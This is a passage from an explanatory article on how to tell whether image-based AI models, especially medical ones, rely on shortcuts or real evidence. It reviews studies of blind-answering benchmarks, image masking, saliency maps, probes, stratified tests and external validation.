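In contrast, training on questions from MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, barely improved the model's score, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It probably gets most of these right from what it already knew. A small gain from training is weak evidence that the questions have no patterns to learn, because a stronger model might find patterns that this one missed, and on CV-Bench the gain varied by several points between runs.

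The random split can also leak information between related cases. Several questions may concern the same room, so a model can learn about the room from one question and use it in another. When the researchers kept all the questions about a room in the same part of the split, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. The procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one graphics processor, so computing time is no reason to skip it.

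A test designer can remove a pattern by varying the answers or rewriting the questions. A model's background knowledge is harder to deal with, and using it isn't always a fault. A model that has read about refrigerators can usually estimate the height of one closely without a picture. In medicine, a model with enough knowledge can name the most common disease for a patient's age and symptoms without seeing the image. It will do well on average but will misdiagnose patients with unusual diseases, and those may be the patients for whom the doctor most needed the image.

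### Which words give the answer away

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for particular cues in 7,706 questions from six medical tests. They gave 13 set-ups of publicly available models each question with different parts missing, then averaged the results. Guessing would score about 22%.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
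| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Without the image, the models kept 79% of their advantage over chance. This behaviour persists in stronger models: GPT-5.4, which is newer and stronger, scored 73.3% with the full input and about 61.6% without the image.

Some of that success is legitimate, because many of the questions describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, which a doctor would use too. The options-only score is harder to defend, because nobody can diagnose a patient from a list of possible answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model on the options, some facts about their length and wording, and the name of the test. The small model scored 38.1% overall and 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%. In 38.5% of MedThinkVQA's questions, the correct option was the longest.

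To test whether models use such cues, the researchers made small edits that removed a cue but kept the medical content and correct answer. They then ran both versions of each question 20 times on each of 17 set-ups.

| Cue in the original | Pairs | Change in accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the correct option has a certain kind of phrase, such as a location or direction | 101 | −4.77 points |
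| Wrong options contain suspicious words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points |

An edit might lower accuracy simply by making the question harder or clumsier, but Wang and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation for the length cue. When they lengthened one or two wrong options in each question, models chose those options 9.5 points more often and the other wrong options 2.9 points less often. General confusion would have spread the errors over all the wrong options. When the researchers instead shortened the correct option and showed only the options, models chose it 6.8 points less often. Medical experts judged 142 of 150 sampled edited questions fully valid and had minor concerns about the other eight.

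The length cue mattered much less to GPT-5.4, which lost 1.8 points, than to a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, which lost 10.7. GPT-5.4's loss was small enough to be due to chance. The 306 questions are only 4% of the collection, so a loss of 6.58 points on them lowers the overall score by about a quarter of a point. The three cues are real, but they can't explain most of the 53.96%. Medical knowledge and the patient histories probably explain much more.

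In another experiment, the researchers erased arrows, circles and similar marks that pointed to the relevant finding in 200 images. Some models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but did almost as well without them. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.05 points, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 3.55.

### Does it help to delete the questions a model can answer blind?

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing tests. They ask several models every question without the images, delete each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then compare the same models on the remaining questions with the images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

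B-Clean deleted three-quarters of these questions, but many of them may still need an image, because a model can guess the right answer without one. A model that guesses among five options is wrong 80% of the time. If three models guess independently, all three are wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the questions. B-Clean would delete the other 49% even if every question needed its image. With four options, the number the paper gives for MMMU-Pro, it would delete about 58%. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which would reduce these figures, but luck must still account for many of the deletions.

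We can estimate how many of a single model's correct answers were lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without the images. If it could reliably answer some questions and guessed the rest with a 20% success rate, about 310 of its correct answers were reliable and about 146, or a third, were lucky guesses. By the same calculation, more than half of Gemini-3-Pro's 335 correct answers were lucky guesses.

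Luck also affects the scores after cleaning. Suppose a test has 1,000 five-option questions whose text contains no cues to the answers. A model can read 400 of the images and answers those questions correctly. On the other 600 it guesses, and it makes the same guess with or without the image. With the images, it gets 400 + 120 right, or 52%. Without them, it gets 200 right by luck: 80 among the questions whose images it can read and 120 among the rest. After we delete those 200 questions, the model with images answers 320 of the remaining 800 correctly, or 40%. Its score falls by 12 points because the deletion removes every lucky guess, even though the test had no cues and the model reads images as well as before.

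MicroVQA seems to show this effect. With the images present, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the cleaned version. Choosing at random would score 20%, so a lack of ability can't explain the result. On the questions that were left, all the guesses it had made without the images were wrong, and it probably repeated many of them when it had the images.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even that comparison needs care, because the ranking changes on two of the three tests involved small differences. On MMMU-Pro, the two models that swapped places were 1.1 points apart on 428 questions, or about five answers. On MedXpertQA-MM, the difference was about ten answers.

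Wang and colleagues' filtered set, also called MedQA-MM, has similar problems. They kept 1,000 of 4,432 questions, chosen partly for difficulty and apparent dependence on the image, and repaired or dropped questions with known cues. Text-only accuracy on this set is 5.21%, although guessing would score at least 20%. Removing every cue would only lower the score to chance, so the selection most likely favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer.

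A model with different habits could therefore score much closer to 20% on the same questions. The text is even still slightly informative, because if the answer these models prefer is right only 5% of the time, someone who rules it out and guesses among the other four will be right about 24% of the time.

The models scored 26.59% on the filtered set with all inputs and 28.47% without the question text, which suggests that the text often misleads them. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, found that the models had followed the text despite clear evidence in the image in 32 of 300 errors, so misleading text explains only some of the errors. In a separate sample of 70 errors, medical experts attributed 29 to a fault in the question or the data. A set of questions that models get wrong will include many faulty ones, so a low score on it may be a poor measure of how well models read images.

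Brown and colleagues filtered VSI-Bench more carefully. They deleted 54% of its questions using hand-written rules based on how predictable the answers were, for example when an object's size was close to the average for its type. The rules did not consider whether a particular model had guessed correctly. The score of a model trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the advantage of having the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4 points on average.

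The random comparison shows that the improvement came from the choice of questions, not from the smaller test size. The improvement was large for only two of the seven models tested, the two that scored highest without the video. The paper's own diagnostic was not rerun on the filtered version.

Random deletion wouldn't reveal the effect of luck in B-Clean, because it would leave the model in the example above at 52% and make the filter look effective. A better check is to score a model that took no part in the filtering. If its guesses were independent of the others', it would stay at 52%. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, would also help, since a model that was right only because it tends to pick B would rarely be right every time.

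### Blacking out part of an image

With medical scans, developers can withhold the organ that matters and keep the rest of the picture. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained a standard network on five versions of the images:

- the full X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
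- the X-ray with a box around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs
- only the box around the lungs

The task was to recognise five conditions. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 whichever version the researchers used for training and testing. Even with the whole box blacked out, the AUC for pneumonia, a lung disease, was 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the edges of the image contained more useful information than those three facts.

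Networks trained on full X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. For three of the conditions, they were close to chance or worse on the lung-only images. Networks trained on lung-only images did well on them, so the poor results may be partly because the first networks had never seen such images.

The masked images still contained some legitimate evidence of disease. Blacking out the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, and one of the five conditions is an enlarged heart. Fluid can also lie just outside the outline. To see how much a person could learn from the masked images, Sourget and colleagues showed some to a radiology resident with five years of experience. Of 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The sample is small, but the result makes it unlikely that real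 signs of disease explain most of the network's success.

On X-rays from another collection, the networks trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest. The networks trained on full images did little better, at 0.56 to 0.72.

The same method gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The researchers used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, in which doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

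| What the network saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

Doctors judge glaucoma by how much of the disc is taken up by the hollow at its centre, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Yet when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one of the two groups, healthy or ill, even the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC of the network that saw only the disc to 1.00. The earlier results alone are therefore not enough for a developer to conclude that the network relies on the disc as it should.

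Masking could not expose the network's use of disc size because the disc is inside the region that counts as evidence. A map of the pixels that influence the network would also highlight the disc, and look just as reassuring. Even blacking out the disc leaves its approximate size visible in the black patch. The experiment shows that the network responds to size, but not how much of the original 0.78 came from natural differences in size. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it may do worse for patients from groups with few photographs in the training data.

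### A flawed test or a model that ignores its input

A high score without the image shows that the image isn't necessary for those questions, but not that a model ignores the image when it has one. To find out what a model does with its input, we have to change the input and see whether the answers change.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. They first removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Clinicians who rated the two sets independently found that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text, so the small fall there has more to do with the questions than with GPT-5.

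The researchers then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many asked only for the diagnosis.

| Model | With the image | Without it | Kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 38% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 36% |
| OpenAI-o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 42% |
| OpenAI-o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | None |

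Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored below that because it usually refused to answer without the image, so its low score understates how well it behaved. The other four models scored far above chance even though experts had checked each question, so reviewing the questions doesn't replace testing models without the image.

The clues seem to come from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20%. One possible reason is that question writers make wrong options resemble the right one, so the right one often has the most in common with the others. Another is that GPT-5 had seen these published questions in training and recognised the set of options. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because replacing the options would lower the score under either one.

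Finally, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini-2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. They see this as a sign that the models had learned to connect particular images with particular answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

The result is also partly encouraging, because GPT-5 switched to the new correct answer about half the time. A model that ignored the images would have kept choosing the old answers, all of which were now wrong, and would have scored close to zero. It would be useful to know how many of GPT-5's errors were the old answer, which would suggest that it ignored the new image, and how many were a third option, which would suggest that it misread the image.

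Together, the two tests allow four conclusions:

| Can a fresh model do well without the image? | Do the existing model's answers follow a changed image? | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The test is flawed, but the model uses the images |
| Yes | No | The test is flawed, and the model ignores the images |
| No | Yes | A good score is some evidence that the model reads the images |
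| No | No | The model should score near chance. If it doesn't, it may have memorised the answers |

In practice, the answers are a matter of degree, as with GPT-5, but the remedies still differ. A flawed test needs better questions, and until it has them, its scores can't support a decision to use any model. If a model doesn't use the images it is given, a better test will reveal the fault, but only different training can correct it.

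A hospital can make the same change with its own records by pairing one patient's history with another patient's X-ray. If the model's report stays the same, the model is relying on the history. If the report changes, the image matters, but the hospital still doesn't know which part of the image caused the change, because the two X-rays may come from different scanners or have different borders.

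## How can one tell which features a trained model relies on?

Giving a model another patient's X-ray can show that the image affects its answer, but not which part of the image does. Developers can narrow this down with four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the developers do | What a clear result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation maps | Calculate which parts of the image the output responds to most | Where a cue might be |
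| Stratified tests and simple baselines | Hold the suspected cue constant, or predict from the cue alone | How much of the performance remains without the cue |
| Cue edits | Change the suspected cue and nothing else | Whether the output depends on the cue |
| External validation | Test on patients from other places or periods | How well the model does there, though not why |

Maps are the most tempting of these, because they need no new data and no list of suspected cues.

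### How an explanation map scores an image

An explanation map marks the pixels that mattered most to a model's output. Developers produce it with an *attribution method*, a formula that gives each pixel a score. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output f changes as one pixel, xᵢ, gets slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with a little random noise added, which makes the map less speckled. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while working back through the network. Integrated gradients starts from a blank image and brightens it step by step into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each earlier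 layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

These methods can disagree even about a model simple enough to understand completely. For example, suppose a model takes two pixels, a and b, and outputs 3a + 0.5b. For an image in which a = 0.1 and b = 1, the gradient ranks a first, because a small change in a has six times the effect of the same change in b. Integrated gradients, starting from a black image, ranks b first, because b contributes 0.5 to the output and a contributes 0.3. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a slight change, while integrated gradients compares the image with a black one. A developer who wants to know whether a model relies on a scanner's mark is asking a different question.

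### Whether maps reveal a cue nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, built models with known faults to test whether someone unaware of a fault could detect it from maps. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone maturity), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only.

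They then checked that the faulty models relied on the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that a model had put in another class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. More than 85% switched in the faulty models. In the sound models used for comparison, fewer than 10% did, whichever cue the researchers added.

When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted it. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. They did the same for models without the fault, which had either learned to ignore the tag or been trained on images without it.

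| Attribution method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the sound models highlight the tag almost as much, and for dogs the gradient map highlights it slightly more. A bright tag on a map therefore gives a developer little basis for saying that the model relied on it. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

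A map cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the test image. The faulty and sound models' maps still differed on such images, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods on hand X-rays. But a developer normally has only one model, with no sound version of it for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people warier, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

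Only the group that had received the warning and used a different tool, TCAV, rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV estimates how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen in advance. It also raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it did not detect the blur. A third kind of tool, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, helped only if the user started from a test image that contained the cue.

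Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can help confirm that a model relies on a visible cue somebody already suspects, provided that the image contains the cue and the map is for the class associated with it. Their models were extreme cases, though. Many real models probably fall between 10% and 85% on their test, and the experiments don't show how well maps would work for those models.

### Highlighted features that carry no information

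In a well-known success for explanation maps, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in these pictures than in those of the other class, cars, so the map appeared to have exposed a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a watermark would have stood out even without such a shortcut.

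In one study, researchers used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to make three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark as a shortcut, and their AUC fell by 0.13 on photographs in which it was equally common on cats and dogs.

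The researchers then used five attribution methods to make maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training (the first set against the second) accounted for at most 3%.

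An edge-detection filter, which highlights sharp boundaries without using any model, produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed the number coding, so that dark pixels had high values instead of low ones. The pictures stayed the same, and the networks' accuracy changed little. But three of the five methods now mostly gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why, since it multiplies by the pixel's value, which for a bright mark is high in one coding and low in the other.

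A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, used brightness as the cue. Four of the five methods gave more importance to brightness in brighter photographs, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth, deconvolution, correctly responded to changes in brightness only in networks that had learned to use it, but it did no better than the others with the watermark.

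Even a map that correctly shows which features a model uses can mislead, because a model sometimes needs a feature that can't predict the target by itself. Suppose dogs' ears have a brightness of 5 and cats' ears a brightness of 3, and half the images of each species have a watermark that adds 2 to both the ear and a patch of background that is otherwise 0. An ear that measures 5 could belong to a dog without the watermark or a cat with it. If the model subtracts the patch's brightness from the ear's, it gets 5 for every dog and 3 for every cat. The patch alone can't distinguish cats from dogs, but the model needs it to classify every image correctly.

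Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A developer who saw the patch on a map and trained the model to ignore it would make the model worse. Clark and colleagues point out that one cannot tell this case from a shortcut by looking at maps.

Their study covers only one type of network and the default settings of each method. It also found that what a model learns has some effect on its maps. On average, the watermark received slightly more importance when it had been informative than when it had been equally common on both animals, and the difference was statistically clear. The difference is too small to see in one map, but it might be detectable across thousands of maps with a second model for comparison.

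### Using maps to choose what to test

Saliency maps can suggest what to test next, even if they aren't proof of what a model relies on. DeGrave and colleagues saw side markers highlighted on COVID-19 X-rays, then swapped the markers to check whether they affected the model's output. If a map highlights something the model doesn't rely on, testing it takes one unnecessary edit. A map could do much more harm if developers see only the lungs highlighted and stop checking for other features.

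Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turn maps into a statistical test, called OSCAR. To find out whether a model that detects fluid around the lungs relies on signs of the patient's sex, they proceed as follows:

1. Train two more models, one that detects fluid but learns from data in which fluid is equally common in men and women, and one that predicts sex.
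2. Make a map for every test image with each of the three models, and divide all the maps into the same regions.
3. Rank the regions in each map by importance, and take each region's median rank over all the images.
4. Remove from the audited model's ranking, and from the sex model's, whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain.
5. Calculate the correlation between what remains of the two rankings.

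A high correlation means that the audited model gives more weight than the balanced one to regions that reveal sex. Prominent edges should affect this correlation less than they affect a single map, because they will tend to rank high for all three models and the fourth step removes much of their effect.

Achara and colleagues tried this on a model trained on 10,000 X-rays, all but 50 of which came from women with fluid or men without it. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how they divided the images. It moved towards zero as they raised the share of exceptions to 40%. In photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the correlation started high and became negative.

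OSCAR still requires someone to name the suspected attribute and record it for every patient. It also needs enough exceptions to train the balanced model, so it could not have helped with the COVID-19 collections in which the source of an image determined its label. The images must be aligned so that a given region shows the same part of the body in every patient. Even then, two models can give weight to the same region for different reasons. For example, one might use the lower chest because breast tissue casts a shadow there, and another because fluid often collects there. Achara and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as correlational.

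### Stratified tests and simple baselines

In a stratified test, developers divide the test cases into groups in which the suspected cue is the same for every case, then calculate the model's performance within each group. This requires no access to the inside of the model. A simple baseline measures how well the cue, or something doctors already know, predicts the label without the model.

Dawood, Minhas and colleagues applied both checks to models that predict a tumour's molecular features from a microscope slide. These features, known as biomarkers, help doctors choose a treatment, and testing for them in a laboratory takes time and money. The team used samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the University of Warwick's news release on their 2026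 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

For some predictions, the models scored just over 80%, while predictions from the tumour's grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already assign this grade based on how abnormal the tissue looks. The models also performed substantially worse within groups of similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer. The release calls the percentages "accuracy scores" but does not specify the measure used.

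One of the researchers' examples concerns mutations in a gene called BRAF. These often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability, in which errors build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A model that learns to recognise instability can therefore predict many BRAF mutations without detecting any sign of the mutation itself. In an invented group of 1,000 tumours, the numbers might be:

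| Tumours | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| With instability | 100 | 100 |
| Without instability | 40 | 760 |

Suppose a model detects instability perfectly and detects nothing else. Of the 140 × 860 = 120,400 pairs of a mutated and an unmutated tumour, it ranks 76,000 correctly and ties on 40,400, so its AUC for BRAF is 0.80, counting each tie as half. Among only the unstable tumours, or only the stable ones, every tumour gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model would not help a patient whose tumour is already known to be unstable. If doctors treated instability as a positive result for BRAF, they would miss 40 of the 140 patients with the mutation and wrongly identify 100 patients without it.

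A model's performance can fall within groups even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours grow faster and look more abnormal, a high grade is real evidence of the mutation, and comparing only high-grade tumours removes that evidence. This matters to a biologist who wants to know what the model has learned, but much less to a pathologist, who already knows the grade and needs to know what the model adds to it.

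The difference between 80% and 75% doesn't settle that question either. Pathologists usually sort tumours into a few grades, so a network that measured abnormality on a finer scale could score above 75% without detecting anything else. It would be more informative to compare the grade alone with the grade and model together. Badgeley and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that hip X-rays added nothing to the hospital variables. If a model can't improve on the grade, says Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the paper, "we've just automated a shortcut". The researchers still see a use for these models in research and in deciding whom to test first, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

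Small groups make stratified results unreliable. An AUC of 0.70 from 20 ill and 20 healthy patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.86, so the model could be nearly useless or good. With 200 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.65 to 0.75. Developers who divide patients by grade, hospital and a second biomarker at once can quickly end up with too few cases in each group.

Good performance within groups also doesn't show that the model ignores the cue. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the model that used both the scanner and a real sign of disease had an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital, the same as the model that used only the sign. The stratified test correctly shows that the first model has learned something real, but it doesn't detect that the model's predicted risks still depend on the scanner.

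### Changing only the suspected cue

To find out whether a model's output depends on a cue, developers can change the cue and leave everything else as it was. Adebayo and colleagues did this with their tags to sort faulty models from sound ones. For a medical model, it is better to record the predicted risk than the predicted class, and to compare the result with an edit that should not matter:

effect of the cue = average change after adding the cue − average change after an irrelevant edit of the same size

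In an invented example, developers add a hospital's marker to 500 X-rays that lack one, and the average predicted risk rises from 10% to 16%. Adding a plain patch of the same size in the same place instead raises it to 11%, so the marker itself accounts for 5 percentage points of the increase.

Whether a 5-point change in predicted risk matters depends on the decision. If doctors order a scan when the risk exceeds 15%, the developers should count how many patients cross that threshold because of the marker. Counting only changes of class, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would miss a patient whose risk went from 5% to 20%, since the model would classify that patient as healthy both times.

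The irrelevant edit is necessary because a model may react to anything unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues' third kind of network had never seen a watermark in training, so it could not have learned to associate one with dogs. Its AUC still fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half of the cats and half of the dogs had a watermark. The direction of the change also helps distinguish a learned cue from an unfamiliar one. A learned cue should push predictions towards the class it appeared with in training, but there is no particular reason to expect this from unfamiliarity alone.

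An edit that leaves the model's prediction unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it, because an overlapping cue may still be in the image. The average effect can also hide large changes in opposite directions, so developers should look at individual patients too. Some cues are also hard to change alone. A developer can easily paste a tag into an X-ray, but making the X-ray look like an older patient's requires altering the bones, heart and lungs, and any of those changes could legitimately affect the diagnosis.

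When nobody can edit the cue in the images, developers can change how common it is in the training data and retrain the model. Achara and colleagues did this by adding exceptions to the link between sex and fluid. The model's accuracy in the group where it did worst rose as they added more exceptions, as we would expect if the model had been relying on sex. Retraining is expensive for a large model and impossible for a hospital that bought its model from a vendor.

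### Information that a model encodes but does not use

A quicker test is to look for the cue inside the model. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and its last layer combines those numbers into an output. Researchers can train a new last layer, called a probe, to predict the hospital or the patient's sex from the same numbers. If the probe predicts the attribute well, the network *encodes* it, but the original last layer may not use it.

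Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain how this can happen. Their argument works even for a network that reduces each image to two numbers, u and v:

| Patient | u | v | u + v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ill, hospital B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
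| Healthy, hospital B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model detects the disease by adding two numbers, u and v. The sum is 2 for ill patients and 0 for healthy patients at both hospitals, so the hospital has no effect on the answer. A probe can identify the hospital every time from the same two numbers by subtracting v from u.

In the opposite case, the disease and the attribute are so closely related in the data that any rule for one also predicts the other. A probe succeeds in both cases, so its success doesn't show which one applies. Glocker and colleagues therefore consider probe results insufficient evidence that a disease model uses a patient's race, though other researchers had interpreted them that way.

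Achara and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. With one type of network, a probe could predict sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the X-ray model that had seen only 50 exceptions and 0.91 from the balanced model, even though the balanced model was much more accurate in its worst group. With a second type, the probe's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.76, so what a model encodes and what it uses sometimes change together.

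Removing from the biased models the direction in the list of numbers that best distinguished men from women did not affect classification performance. Even so, the models' poor results in some groups suggest that they relied on sex. One possible explanation is that a network can store the same information in several ways, so removing one leaves the others.

In shortcut testing, a method that Brown, Tomasev and others published in 2023, developers train several versions of a model that encode an attribute, such as age, more or less strongly. They then check whether the gap in performance between young and old patients changes with the strength of the encoding. If it does, the model's use of age probably contributes to the gap. If the gap stays the same while the encoding varies widely, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as a disease that is harder to see in older people. According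 to Achara and colleagues' summary of the results, clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

A feature that a model encodes but doesn't use can still cause problems later. Someone who adapts the two-number model above to a new task will train a new last layer, which can learn to use u − v if the disease is more common at hospital A in the new training data. The same thing probably happened in Kömen and colleagues' experiment with pathology models, where the classifiers began to use the medical centre once the researchers linked it to the labels.

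### What a test at another hospital can show

External validation is the usual evidence that a model works outside the place where its developers built it, but many models never undergo it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* found confirmed independent external validation in only 173 of the 705 studies it reviewed (24.5%).

A model that does equally well at a second hospital may still rely on a cue that both hospitals share, as DeGrave and colleagues suspected of their COVID-19 models. The problem is worse in the BRAF example because the link between the mutation and instability comes from biology, not one hospital's habits. If the second hospital's 1,000 tumours have the same numbers as the first's, the model's AUC will again be 0.80, and it still won't detect BRAF. If the second hospital has as many mutated tumours and as many unstable ones, but only 40 are both,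 the AUC falls to 0.55. The model is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which hospital the developers choose.

Clark and colleagues' photographs show how hard it is to interpret a fall. The table gives the AUC of each kind of network on each kind of test set.

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally common | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
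| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut. They lost 0.06 when the watermark was missing and 0.13 when it was present but uninformative. Testing at a second hospital that never uses the cue could therefore make a shortcut look less serious than it is. The networks in the last row could not have learned the shortcut, yet they lost 0.05 on photographs with watermarks mostly on dogs. A loss of 0.05 or 0.06 alone therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on a cue or was tested on something unfamiliar.

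A model's AUC can also fall at a new hospital because the mix of patients is different. Suppose a model distinguishes advanced disease from healthy tissue with an AUC of 0.95, and early disease with an AUC of 0.70, at every hospital. At a specialist centre where 80% of the ill patients have advanced disease, its overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.90. At a general hospital where only 20% do, it is 0.75. The model uses the same real evidence at both hospitals, but the general hospital's cases are harder.

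Developers can check for this by choosing test cases from the first hospital, repeating some if necessary, so that the patient mix matches the second hospital's. In this example, the specialist centre's AUC would also drop to 0.75, so the patient mix would explain the whole difference. If it stayed at 0.90, they would have to look for another cause.

Glocker and colleagues used such resampling to compare racial groups within two large American collections of chest X-rays. In one of them, CheXpert, fluid around the lungs appeared in 41% of White patients' X-rays and 33% of Black patients', and the Black patients were several years younger on average. Correcting for differences like these removed only part of the gap in the models' error rates. The two collections differ even more from each other. About 9% of the X-rays in CheXpert show no abnormality, compared with 31% in the other collection,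 MIMIC-CXR, so a model moved from one to the other would be used on very different patients even if the scanners were identical.

Resampling can correct only for recorded characteristics, and it can't supply data on patients the first hospital never saw. If the specialist centre had only ten patients with early disease, the corrected AUC would depend heavily on those ten, however often the developers resampled them.

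## How can one tell that the inputs are too weak for the decision?

A model can use only real evidence and perform equally well at every hospital, yet still make too many mistakes to be useful. Its developers then have to choose between building a better model and collecting different inputs. If a second model given the same inputs does much better on new cases, the first model was poor. Showing that the inputs are too weak is harder, because it means showing that no model could do well with them, and developers can try only some models. The most thorough attempts come from social science, where researchers have invited many teams to predict the same outcomes from the same data.

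### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The study's researchers collected data at each child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, which gave them 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, including income, the parents' relationship, test scores and teachers' reports.

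The teams had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been through an eviction
- how much material hardship the household had faced
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

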